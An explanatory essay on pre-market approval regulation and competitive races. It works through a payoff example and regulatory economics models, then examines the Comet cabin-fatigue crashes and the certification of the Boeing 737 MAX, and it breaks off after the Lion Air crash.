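# Pre-market approval and industry races: aviation, drugs, devices, cars, social media and frontier AI

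## What a pre-market gate is and how it could slow a race

A pre-market gate is a rule that bars a firm from selling a new product until a public authority has approved it. Most countries have such a rule for new medicines, and an aviation authority must certify an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers. Other products need no such approval. American carmakers certify for themselves that their models meet federal safety standards, and the big social media companies launched their services without asking a regulator. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and AI companies have argued over whether frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, should also need approval before release.

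The usual argument for a gate is that an authority can stop a dangerous product before it hurts anyone. A second argument applies when several firms are building the same product. If the first to market takes most of the money, each firm has a reason to rush its safety work. A rule that holds all of them back until they have done that work might remove the reason. Critics reply that the delay keeps useful products from people who need them, and that firms will still cut corners on whatever the required tests leave out.

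### Testing plus a veto

A pre-market gate requires a firm to test its product before release and lets the regulator block its sale based on the results. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation and model it on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. Most hurdles that governments put in front of new products are weaker. For example, a licence that a firm gets by paying a fee and filling in a form controls entry to a market, but the regulator learns nothing about the product from it. Even the FDA doesn't require approval for everything it regulates. It inspects food but generally does not approve it before sale, as Carpenter (2024) noted in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of the same argument.

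The testing and the veto depend on each other. A regulator can dictate how a firm runs its trials because the firm needs its approval, and that leverage shrinks once approval is granted. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the makers had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments for post-approval studies. Some of the remaining studies may have needed more time, but no firm could have sold a drug with its pre-approval trials that incomplete.

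Several other arrangements resemble gates but do not require approval before sale. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets a published standard, and the regulator checks after sale. Under notification, the firm must give the authority certain information but need not wait for an answer. The 2023 American executive order on AI worked this way. It required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government but did not require its approval. Under voluntary review, a firm invites outsiders to test its product before release but may ignore their findings. Liability applies only after harm, when a court orders the firm to pay the injured.

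Regulators can combine these arrangements. The FDA approves a drug before sale, then conducts post-market surveillance, watching for harm with the power to change labels or pull the product. A regulator may also keep its veto but let the maker's own staff do some of the checking, which is called delegation. The gate still exists in law, but how well it works in practice depends on what those employees feel free to report.

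### Races, and how to tell whether a gate slowed one

A race here means competition in which being first is profitable enough to tempt firms to cut safety work. Much competition isn't a race in this sense. If the runner-up earns nearly as much as the winner, a firm loses little by spending an extra year on tests. The temptation grows with the gap between the winner's and the runner-up's earnings, and with the time the safety work takes.

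Four measures show whether a gate changed a race:

- Was the launch later than it would otherwise have been?
- Was more tested?
- Did being first pay less?
- Did less harm reach the public?

A later launch is the easiest of these effects to observe and probably the least informative, because a slow office can delay a product without anyone learning more about it. Showing that a gate led to more testing requires knowing what the firm would have tested anyway, since firms also test for their own reasons. The reward for being first could even increase, because if approval is expensive enough to keep rivals out, the firm that gets through may have the market to itself for years. Harm to the public matters most and is the hardest to count, since nobody records accidents that didn't happen. The count should also include harm to people who went without a good product while the authority decided.

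### A worked example

Two hypothetical firms, A and B, could launch the same product today. Whoever reaches the market first earns 100 and the other earns 40. If they arrive together, each earns 70. The product may have a visible hazard, which takes a year to test for, and a hidden one, which takes another year. A firm can expect to lose 15 through lawsuits, recalls and lost customers if it skips the test for the visible hazard, and 10 if it skips the test for the hidden one. Each cell in the table shows what A earns, and B's payoffs are symmetric.

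| | B skips both tests | B tests for the visible hazard only | B tests for both hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A skips both tests** | 45 | 75 | 75 |
| **A tests for the visible hazard only** | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| **A tests for both hazards** | 40 | 40 | 70 |

The 45 in the top left is a tie, 70, less the 15 and the 10. The 30 below it is second place, 40, less 10 for the hidden hazard. (A firm could also test for the hidden hazard alone, but that takes the same year and leaves it with the larger loss, so it never would.)

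Without a gate, both firms skip all testing, launch today and earn 45 each. Whatever B does, A earns less by testing for both hazards than by skipping both tests (40 against 45, 40 against 75, or 70 against 75). The same is true for B, so each firm can work out that the other won't test for both. That rules out the right-hand column, the only one where testing for just the visible hazard earns the most (90). In the other two columns, skipping everything earns more than testing for the visible hazard (45 against 30, and 75 against 60).

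Suppose an authority now refuses sale to any product without the visible test. This removes the top row and the left-hand column. A can still choose whether to test for the hidden hazard, but it earns more by skipping that test, making 60 instead of 40 if B also skips it and 90 instead of 70 if B doesn't. Both firms skip it, launch after a year and earn 60 each.

The gate has raised each firm's payoff by 15, from 45 to 60, by requiring a visible test that both could have run without it. Neither would have, because a firm that runs the visible test alone falls from 45 to 30. A promise between them wouldn't hold either, since a firm that broke it would collect 75 instead of 60. The same problem remains with the hidden test. If both firms tested for everything, they would earn 70 each, but either could then get 90 by dropping the hidden test and arriving a year ahead. For a firm to run that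 test unprompted, skipping it would have to cost more than 30, which is what a firm gains by moving from second place to a tie, or from a tie to first.

On the four measures, the gate delays the launch by a year and adds a test for one more hazard. First place is still worth 100 and second place 40, but neither firm can now win by skipping the visible test. The table doesn't show the effect on harm, because the 15 and the 10 are only the firms' own losses. It leaves out injuries that lead to neither lawsuits nor lost sales, as well as the loss to buyers who wait a year. The 60 is a better result for the firms, but whether the public is better off depends on numbers that the example doesn't include.

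The firms in the example neglect the hidden hazard with or without the gate. A real gate might cause such neglect if a firm paid for the required test out of its budget for other tests.

### Why a veto produces more testing

In the example, the law orders one particular test. Regulators are often less specific, setting a standard and leaving the firm to work out how much evidence will meet it. Carpenter and Ting (2007) modelled this in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, with one firm and one regulator. Neither knows the product's true quality, but the firm has a better estimate. The firm can pay for up to two public trials, and at any stage it can apply for approval, run another trial if it has one left, or give up. The regulator's standard is higher than the firm's own.

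Invented numbers that fit the model's assumptions can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, and the firm's private knowledge is equivalent to ten past trials, with three successes for a strong product and two for a weak one. Expected quality is then 0.30 or 0.20. The firm's earnings rise with quality and never fall below zero, so without a regulator it would sell at once, since a trial would cost money without changing that decision. Now suppose the regulator requires expected quality of at least 0.32. One successful trial raises the strong product to 4/11, or about 0.36, which is enough for approval. It raises the weak product only to 3/11, or about 0.27, so that product needs a second success. The requirement therefore leads a firm that would have run no trials to run at least one.

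The regulator still makes mistakes because it sees the trial results but not what the company privately knows about its product. After one success, a weak product looks the same as a strong one. In some of the model's equilibria, the regulator refuses a share of applications with one success, which discourages companies with weak products from applying. The worst products drop out, but those just below the approval standard often pass. Carpenter and Ting therefore expect regulators to approve some bad products and refuse or delay some good ones. As examples, they cite the approval of the painkiller Vioxx and the late arrival in the United States of beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs.

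Much of the selection among drugs happens before the regulator makes a decision. Of the 16,723 drugs in their data with reliable records of human trials, firms had submitted 2,789, about one in six, to the FDA. This is only weak evidence for the model, since some of the rest were still in development and drugs also fail because they don't work or wouldn't sell.

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for research and profits from approval whether the product is good or bad, and an evaluator who gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. If the gain is 1 and the loss is 3, an evaluator who had to decide on the spot would approve only if at least 75% sure that the product was good. If the company can apply only once, it stops testing as soon as the evidence reaches that threshold, because further research could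 only hurt its chances. Henry and Ottaviani compare this to the early twentieth century, when American drug makers could sell what they liked and doctors decided what to use.

A 1938 law let the FDA withhold approval until a company produced more evidence. In the model, an evaluator with that power always uses it, because it benefits from the extra research and the company pays for it. The company tests promising products for longer, so approved products have more evidence behind them. But it also gives up sooner on doubtful products, some of which might have turned out well, because a higher standard lowers the expected return on each further trial. After its powers grew in 1962, the FDA could announce its standard in advance. In the model, an evaluator that can do this does best to set the standard slightly lower than it otherwise would, which benefits both sides because companies don't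 give up as early.

In this model, whether society gains from the veto depends on how expensive research is and how much harm delay does. If research were free and delay harmless, an evaluator with a standard fixed in advance would never approve a bad product or reject a good one, while companies left to themselves would get too many bad products approved. Henry and Ottaviani find that this ranking largely reverses when trials are expensive or delay is harmful, because the evaluator ignores the company's costs and profits, demands too much evidence, and loses good products.

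Both of these models include only one company, so they don't show that gates would work badly in a race, where delay is very painful. In the table, the two firms' takings before losses always add up to 140, so whatever A loses by arriving second, B gains. A rule that delays both firms cancels this transfer. What remains is the benefit buyers miss by getting the product a year later, which may be large or small.

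A gate can also influence firms beyond the product under review. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug companies make most of their profit on their newest products, partly because of patents, so they have good reason to keep good relations with a regulator they will deal with again. A start-up with one product has less to lose. In his draft, Carpenter left open whether the extra testing is worthwhile, because that depends partly on how far the results are a public good, useful to people other than the firm that paid for them.

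### Rules before sale or liability afterwards

Instead of using a gate, a government could let injured people sue. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, listed four factors for choosing between the two methods: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each method costs to run. He formalized the argument in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Journals published both papers in 1984.

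In the model, a firm spends *x* on care, the probability of an accident *p(x)* falls as *x* rises, and an accident does harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p(x)h*. A firm that fears only lawsuits instead minimises *x* + *p(x)q*·min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the chance that a victim sues and *y* is everything the firm owns. If *q* is below one, or the harm exceeds the firm's assets, the firm takes too little care. A regulator avoids this problem, but it can't tell how much harm each firm might do, so it sets one standard for all, which is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous.

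To see which failing is worse, let the accident probability be 1/(2 + *x*), where *x* is a firm's level of care, and suppose an accident would cause harm of 36 at half the firms and 164 at the other half. The best uniform standard sets care at 8, for an average total cost of 18. If every victim sues and every firm can pay, liability lowers that cost to about 16.8 because each firm matches its care to its own risk. If only one victim in four sues, liability costs about 21.5, so the uniform standard does better. Shavell found more generally that rules do better when firms can often escape suits or can't pay, and when they differ little from one another. In an extension, he added a risk that only the regulator knows about, which strengthens the case for rules where firms underestimate it.

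He also found that using both is usually best. The standard can then be lower than it would be alone, because liability pushes the more dangerous firms beyond it. Liability also costs less to enforce, a point Shavell returned to in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012), because a court looks into a firm's care only after something has gone wrong, while an inspector has to check the harmless firms as well.

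Shavell's firms don't race, but his reasoning also applies to the table. Suppose a firm that skips the hidden test does 40 of harm but loses only 10, because one victim in four sues. If every victim sued, the firm would lose 40, which is above the threshold of 30, so both firms would run the hidden test without a rule requiring it. Liability can therefore address a hazard that a gate misses, as long as the victims can find out what hurt them and the firm still has the money to compensate them.

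Under negligence law, as Polisar's *From Individual to System Blame* describes it, a firm is liable only for failing to prevent dangers that it could reasonably have foreseen. A firm may well escape liability the first time somebody is injured by a hazard that no one had looked for, but it is liable if it repeats the error.

Approval can weaken liability further if the law treats it as a defence. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, made a reasonable case that firms that comply with safety standards should face no liability in some situations and only reduced penalties in others. Courts make mistakes, and the fear of a wrong verdict keeps firms out of useful work. Safety standards set beforehand can reduce that fear. In the worked example, a full shield from liability would hurt everyone except the firms. If the 10 consists of damages, it drops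 to zero. Each firm then earns 70, the same as if both had tested for everything, and the product goes on sale with the hidden hazard still in it.

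## The de Havilland Comet and British airworthiness certification

The firms in the worked example know about the hidden hazard and choose not to test for it, whereas de Havilland thought it had already tested for the hazard in its Comet, the world's first jet airliner. The British government certified the Comet in January 1952. In 1954 two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean within three months of each other, killing all 56 people on board.

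### How Britain approved airliners

Aviation authorities today usually approve an aircraft's design once, through type certification, and the maker can then build copies. In Britain in the early 1950s, each airliner needed its own certificate of airworthiness before it could carry passengers. The aviation minister issued it on the advice of the Air Registration Board, a company founded in 1937 that wrote the safety requirements and examined new designs. Airlines and manufacturers held eight of the 18 seats on the Board's council, and insurers held four. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) describes this system. The Board could demand more of a new type than its published requirements did, or accept less if satisfied that the aircraft was still safe. It also let approved manufacturers' own inspectors supervise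 construction, an arrangement that Lord Cohen, the judge who led the inquiry, thought essentially sound.

The requirements grew largely out of accidents. Britain held its first public inquiry into a civil air accident after a crash near Croydon killed eight people on Christmas Eve 1924, and the authorities enlarged the aerodrome as a result. Metal fatigue also came to the industry's attention through failures. A metal part that can bear a large steady load may still crack under a smaller load applied many times. Aircraft designers in the 1930s paid little or no attention to this and concentrated on static strength, the load a structure can bear once (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2015). Around 1950, the wings of some transport aircraft failed unexpectedly early in rough air, and manufacturers began to test wings by loading and unloading them repeatedly.

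They did not do the same for cabins. No pressurised cabin was known to have failed from fatigue, and engineers saw less reason to worry about cabins than wings. Gusts strike a wing constantly, but a cabin takes its main load only once per flight, when the aircraft climbs into thin air and cabin pressure pushes outwards on the skin.

### The first jet airliner

De Havilland had built only military aircraft during the war, including jet fighters. It thought another conventional airliner would be a poor way back into the civil market, so it began designing a jet in September 1946. In January 1947, the state airline BOAC and the Ministry of Supply agreed to buy Comets without waiting for a prototype, which let the company start preparing its factory at once. The prototype flew in July 1949. A Canadian rival, the Avro Jetliner, flew two weeks later but never went into production, according to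 *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a review by the US Federal Aviation Administration.

Early jet engines used so much fuel that the Comet had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, and its structure had to be as light as possible. The cabin pressure exceeded the pressure outside by 8.25 pounds per square inch, about 50% more than usual.

The Board required a cabin to show no permanent deformation at one and a third times its working pressure and not to break below twice its working pressure, as did the international standard. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for two and a half times the working pressure and tested two large sections of it to double, because it wanted a wide margin against a window or door blowing out. It also believed, as the Board did, that a cabin undamaged by double pressure would not fail from fatigue in service. The FAA notes that a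 British rule of 1948 already required the chance of a disastrous fatigue failure to be "extremely remote". The requirements didn't yet call for any repeated-pressure test to show that a cabin met that rule.

The Comet received its certificate on 22 January 1952, according to the RAF Museum's *British Civil Aviation in 1952*. It entered passenger service on 2 May, flying from London to South Africa.

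Service soon revealed faults that certification had missed. According to Australian Aviation's *DH Comet Pt 11*, investigators of take-off accidents at Rome in October 1952 and Karachi in March 1953 found that the aircraft would not reach flying speed if the pilot held its nose too high. De Havilland changed the wing's leading edge. In May 1953 a Comet broke up in a violent storm near Calcutta, killing 43 people. An Indian court blamed the storm, or the pilot's handling of the aircraft in it, and Cohen later saw no sufficient reason to disagree.

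Engineers had begun to worry about the effect of repeated pressurisation on cabins. In October 1952 a committee on military transports drafted a requirement for 10,000 repeated pressure loadings, and in June 1953 the Board proposed 15,000 for civil aircraft, at a load above the working pressure to allow for differences between cabins of the same design. No Comet had yet made more than about 800 pressurised flights. In July de Havilland began repeatedly loading the front section it had used for its strength tests to about the working pressure. The skin cracked at the corner of a window in September, after 16,000 cycles. Including 2,000 cycles from earlier tests, the section had withstood 18,000, while the company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights in its life.

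### Elba, the return to service and Naples

On 10 January 1954, Comet G-ALYP left Rome for London. About 20 minutes later, its captain's radio message to another BOAC aircraft stopped partway through. The Comet fell into the sea off Elba, and all 35 people on board died.

BOAC stopped its Comet services at once, though the minister left the certificate in force. A committee of the airline, the Board and de Havilland listed possible causes, including vibration of the control surfaces and fatigue in the wing, and thought fire the most likely. It worried about the window panels but not about fatigue in the cabin's structure, because de Havilland still thought the 18,000 cycles had settled that question. The airline made many modifications, and Lord Brabazon, the Board's chairman, told the minister that these would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". A separate advisory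 body, the Air Safety Board, admitted that no one had found a satisfactory cause but also recommended a return to normal service.

Comets began carrying passengers again on 23 March. On 8 April another, G-ALYY, broke up near Naples at a similar point in its climb from Rome, killing 21 people. This time the minister withdrew the certificate from every Comet.

### The water tank at Farnborough

The government gave the investigation to the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, its aeronautical research centre. The centre's director, Arnold Hall, noticed that the modifications made after Elba seemed to rule out many possible causes. On 18 April he ordered a test of a complete Comet cabin under repeated pressure.

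Engineers built a tank around a Comet, G-ALYU, and filled the tank and the cabin with water. They repeatedly pumped extra water into the cabin to imitate the pressure of a flight and then released it, while bending the wings to imitate gusts. Water made the test safer because it hardly compresses. With air, a burst cabin would have exploded with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence.

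G-ALYU had made 1,230 pressurised flights for BOAC. After the equivalent of 1,830 more in the tank, its cabin split open from the corner of a window. Percy Walker, the head of Farnborough's structures department, estimated that the total of 3,060 corresponded to about 2,500 flights in service, because the tank test left out vibration and some other loads.

The wreckage off Elba confirmed the result. Farnborough widened the search area, and an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof containing two windows for radio aerials. The first crack had started there, and experts found signs of fatigue beside a bolt hole at the corner of one window. The Naples wreckage lay too deep to recover, so Cohen could only say that the same cause was possible for that crash.

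Walter Tye, the Board's chief technical officer, wasn't fully convinced. If a typical cabin lasted 3,000 flights, he thought it improbable that two would fail after about 1,000. Walker replied that cabins built to the same drawings could differ in fatigue life by a factor of at least nine, and these three differed by a factor of just over three. Tye had no other explanation, and de Havilland accepted Farnborough's conclusion.

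### Why de Havilland's own test misled

The 1953 fatigue test gave the wrong result because the company ran it on a cabin section it had already overloaded. The table compares that section with the three Comets.

| Cabin | Highest pressure before failure | Pressurisations at failure |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | 2 times working pressure | 18,000 |
| G-ALYU, in the tank | 1⅓ times | 3,060 |
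| G-ALYP, off Elba | 1⅓ times | 1,290 |
| G-ALYY, near Naples | 1⅓ times | 900 |

Stress in a cabin's skin is highest beside openings, and it was particularly high at the corners of the Comet's squarish windows. Farnborough estimated that it reached about 43,000 pounds per square inch at the edge of a corner during normal flight. The alloy breaks at about 65,000. Doubling the cabin pressure should have doubled the stress at the corner to 86,000 and torn the skin, yet de Havilland's test section had survived that pressure undamaged.

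The section survived because the alloy is ductile. Once the metal at the corner reached its elastic limit, it stretched permanently and the surrounding skin carried more of the load. When the engineers released the pressure, most of the skin sprang back to its original size and squeezed the small stretched area. At ordinary working pressure, that squeeze offset part of the pull, so the corner was under much less stress than before. Fatigue life rises steeply as stress falls, and the section could therefore last thousands of cycles longer than a new cabin.

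Comets in service had never been taken to double pressure, so their window corners kept the full stress. The FAA calls the process cold-working and emphasises that it hardened the metal, while Cohen's technical advisers emphasised that it changed how the stress was spread. The two accounts are compatible, and on either one the 18,000-cycle result applied only to a cabin that had first been overloaded. Cohen called this at least a partial explanation. De Havilland had also closed the open end of the test section with a stiff bulkhead close to the windows, which may have changed the stress around them.

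A single test is also weak evidence when cabins vary so much. Even without the overloading, a section that lasted 18,000 cycles could have been unusually strong, and with a ninefold spread the weakest cabin of the same design might have lasted only 2,000.

De Havilland's chief structural engineer, R. H. T. Harper, told the inquiry that he had been aware that the earlier loading might lengthen the section's life. He thought the margin was so large that it didn't matter. Cohen considered this view reasonable given what engineers knew then.

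### Haste or ignorance

Cohen found no negligence, and the evidence about the design years supports him. De Havilland had gone well beyond the required strength tests, and the Board shared its mistaken belief about what those tests proved. The missing test would not have delayed the company for long. Farnborough had its tank running about seven weeks after Hall gave the order, though this took a remarkable effort and the resources of the state. De Havilland spent more than five years bringing the Comet into service, so it had little to gain by saving a few months on a test it thought necessary. The test would also have used up a complete cabin, but the company more likely omitted it because it saw no need for it.

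Engineers had studied metal fatigue for about a century, and the ministry issued a statement on fatigue in aircraft a month before the Comet's first passenger flight, according to the RAF Museum's chronology. When the inquiry opened, the government's lawyer cited Nevil Shute's novel *No Highway*, whose hero predicts that an airliner will crash because of fatigue, according to Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter*. But the industry hadn't considered that a cabin could wear out after a thousand flights. De Havilland might have discovered this by calculation. It estimated the stress near the window corner at 28,000 pounds per square inch, but that was an average over two or three inches of skin. It didn't calculate the peak stress at the edge because it trusted tests more. Cohen didn't blame the company for this, but he recommended wider use of calculation and of strain gauges, which measure how far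 metal stretches.

The signs of haste before 1952 are weaker. BOAC ordered the aircraft before it existed, and Key.Aero's *de Havilland DH106 Comet* reports that passenger service began barely three months after certification. These facts show that Britain was in a hurry, but not that anyone dropped a test to save time.

The case that commercial and national interests mattered is stronger after the launch. By the summer of 1953, de Havilland and the Board both knew that cabin fatigue was an open question, yet Comets kept carrying passengers while the company tested a second-hand section. Testing a new cabin would have been more reliable but more expensive. After the Elba crash, the Comet returned to service in just over ten weeks, with the cause still unknown. Cohen defended that decision too, arguing that no country normally grounded a whole type after one unexplained accident. Nothing he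 recorded shows that anyone kept the Comet flying because of a rival. Still, everyone involved had a commercial or national stake in believing the 18,000-cycle test result, and none of them asked for a second test until 21 more people had died. I think ignorance better explains how the fault got through certification, while reluctance to stop flying better explains why it stayed hidden afterwards.

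### The race and the rules afterwards

American officials may have delayed the Comet, though the evidence is thin. Pan American World Airways had ordered a later version, the Comet 3. In April 1953, Aviation Week (1953) reported that the airline had reopened its contract, that the deadline for American certification would probably slip, and that observers thought the American authority's objections were largely "political". The authority said it wanted to work with the British Board on early certification. This suggests that it raised objections and delayed certification but did not refuse it. The report isn't evidence that the Americans had spotted the weakness at the windows, since de Havilland's long fatigue test didn't begin until that July.

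Britain lost most of its lead because of the accidents. Boeing's prototype jet first flew in July 1954, while the Comets were grounded. De Havilland redesigned its aircraft with thicker skin and new windows, and the Comet 4 entered service in 1958. That October BOAC used it to open the first transatlantic jet service, about three weeks before Pan American began its own with the Boeing 707. The 707 was much larger and outsold the Comet several times over. Its size might have won it the market anyway, but de Havilland had lost four years in which it could have sold Comets with almost no competition.

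In November 1954, before Cohen had reported, the Board announced that it would require tank tests of complete cabins. It expected to need at least two airframes of each new type, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests. A British requirement of July 1956 directly addressed de Havilland's mistake by calling for a fatigue test of a complete cabin that had not already been used for strength tests.

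Designers also changed how they dealt with cracks. The Comet followed the safe-life approach, in which the maker estimates how long a part will last and the airline repairs or replaces it before then. This approach provides no backup if the estimate is wrong. Boeing and others built their jets to be fail-safe, with spare load paths and features that stop cracks from spreading, so that a cabin could survive the failure of one part. This can make an aircraft heavier or more complicated. Later standards combined the two approaches and added regular inspections, timed to find damage before it makes the aircraft unsafe.

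### The four measures

Certification probably did little to delay the Comet's launch. The certificate came two and a half years after the first flight, but de Havilland and BOAC spent that time on their own tests and proving flights, and Cohen recorded no complaint that the Board had held them up. The long delay came later, when the minister used his power to withdraw the certificate.

Before May 1952, certification added almost nothing to the testing of the cabin, because de Havilland was already doing more than the Board asked. The Board's 1953 proposal helped prompt the fatigue test, but the test came too late and used the wrong specimen. The rules introduced after the accidents had a much larger effect. Testing a whole airframe to destruction in a tank no longer put a manufacturer at a disadvantage, because its competitors had to do the same to get a British certificate.

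The accidents, not certification, made being first less profitable. De Havilland bore the cost of discovering how quickly a pressurised cabin could wear out, and Boeing and every other manufacturer learned this without that expense.

Certification did not prevent the accidents off Elba and Naples, which killed 56 people. Nobody can count the accidents that the later tests prevented, but the tests did not prevent every fatigue accident. The FAA notes that fatigue caused further fuselage accidents years later.

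## The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated certification

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul jet with new engines that would burn about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been thinking of replacing its rival 737 with an entirely new aircraft. Then, in July 2011, American Airlines, a long-standing Boeing customer, placed a large order with Airbus. Within weeks Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead, and called the new version the 737 MAX. The FAA approved the first model in March 2017. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

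Competition with Airbus put the programme under heavy pressure, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report that the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. Managers kept a clock in their conference room counting down to the aircraft's first power-on and first flight. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the retesting of the aircraft's electronics to save money.

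### Amending an old certificate

A maker that alters an approved aircraft can apply to amend the existing type certificate. It then has to show that the altered parts, and any parts they affect, meet the standards, while the rest of the aircraft keeps its old approval. The American Changed Product Rule normally requires the altered parts to meet current standards, but allows older ones if the change is not significant, or if meeting the current standards would be impractical or add little to safety.

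The FAA had certified the original 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the MAX had met a mixture of rules dating from 1967 to 2012, when Boeing applied for certification. Boeing had correctly followed the procedure for certifying derivatives. The panel thought this procedure worked for separate changes but did not show how multiple changes would interact or how pilots would cope with them.

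Amending an existing certificate was quicker than certifying a new aircraft. The MAX took about five and a half years from launch to approval. The all-new 787 had taken more than seven, though manufacturing problems caused much of its delay. Airbus also amended an existing certificate for the A320neo, which reached airlines in early 2016, more than a year before the MAX. The rule therefore didn't favour either company, since both benefited from keeping an old airframe.

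The exceptions also affected the cockpit. Since 1982, most newly certified airliners have had a central display that lists faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. The FAA let Boeing leave this display out of the MAX after the company argued that adding one would be impractical and expensive. The House committee thought such a display might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both accidents.

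Training mattered even more to the sale. The FAA decides how much extra training pilots need when they move from one version of an aircraft to the next, and simulator sessions are expensive for an airline with thousands of pilots. In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders by 2017 and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Boeing made avoiding simulator training a design objective. In 2013 an engineer proposed adding a computed airspeed reading, like the 787's, to check the aircraft's sensors against. Managers refused because of the cost and because the FAA might then have required simulator training.

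### A small software function that grew

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s, and because the 737 sits close to the ground, Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. When the nose was raised steeply, the engines pushed it up further, and the controls became lighter as the aircraft approached a stall. The rules require the controls to become steadily heavier, so that the pilot must pull harder. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilot. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes MCAS as a way to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

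Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. It acted only if the aircraft was turning hard and flying at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. It could move the stabiliser by at most about 0.6 degrees. Flight tests showed a similar handling problem at low speed, and in March 2016 the programme's two senior managers approved a redesign. Engineers raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the hard-turn requirement, since an aircraft close to a stall at low speed would not meet that condition.

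The redesign made a faulty sensor much more dangerous. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so without the second condition a single false reading could activate it. If the pilots moved the stabiliser back, the software reset and could push the nose down again a few seconds later. The Joint Authorities Technical Review asked whether poor communication had kept people from noticing the effects of the change from a relatively benign system to a "much more aggressive" one.

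Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of MCAS failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer and one of the two managers who approved the redesign, told the House committee that he hadn't known that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could act repeatedly.

Hours after the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company take MCAS out of the flight crew manual. The FAA agreed, but the officials who made that decision learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the request with the approval. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training-requirements group about MCAS. A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

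### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it delegates some of the work, mainly through a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. Under this programme, Boeing runs a unit of its own employees, known as authorised representatives, who confirm on the FAA's behalf that designs meet the standards. They are meant to act for the FAA, but Boeing pays them and controls their careers. In an internal survey in 2016, while Boeing was certifying the MAX, 39% of the representatives who answered said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

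The committee traced several occasions on which representatives knew about a problem with the MAX:

| Date | What representatives knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took over 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic" | At least four representatives learned of this, and the committee found no evidence that any told the FAA |
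| June 2013 | Boeing planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, fearing more certification work and training if it seemed new | One representative agreed to the plan |
| December 2015 | A representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS | Boeing delivered the aircraft with MCAS relying on one sensor |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty readings | Colleagues discounted the concerns, and the representative did not tell the FAA |
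| August 2017 | A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet | A representative accepted a plan to fix it in 2020 |

FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond to a fault like the one in the 2012 simulator test within four seconds. The test result should have led Boeing to question that assumption. Boeing had no legal duty to report the result, and the committee accepted that the representatives had not broken FAA rules every time they stayed silent.

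The FAA also had weaknesses. The joint panel found that the agency had assigned too few specialists to the MAX's new design, Insurance Journal (2019) reported. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel also found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge how Boeing proposed to certify it. The committee added that the agency's offices communicated badly with one another. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff in 2020, 43% of respondents said the agency delegated too much.

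The committee blamed excessive delegation for eroding the FAA's ability to supervise Boeing. The joint panel took no position on whether delegation was desirable, and asked whether a less bureaucratic process would help people share information. The table gives more support to the committee. Much of the information the FAA needed was held by the unit that was supposed to represent it, and changing the amount of paperwork would not have stopped the representatives from working to Boeing's schedule. But even if the FAA's own engineers had done all the checking, they would have depended on Boeing to describe MCAS, so ending delegation would not by itself have ensured that they learned of the 2016 redesign.

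### Two crashes and a risk estimate

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a newly fitted angle-of-attack sensor. The sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser, which saved the aircraft. The captain didn't record that step in the maintenance log. The next day, another crew flew the aircraft as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

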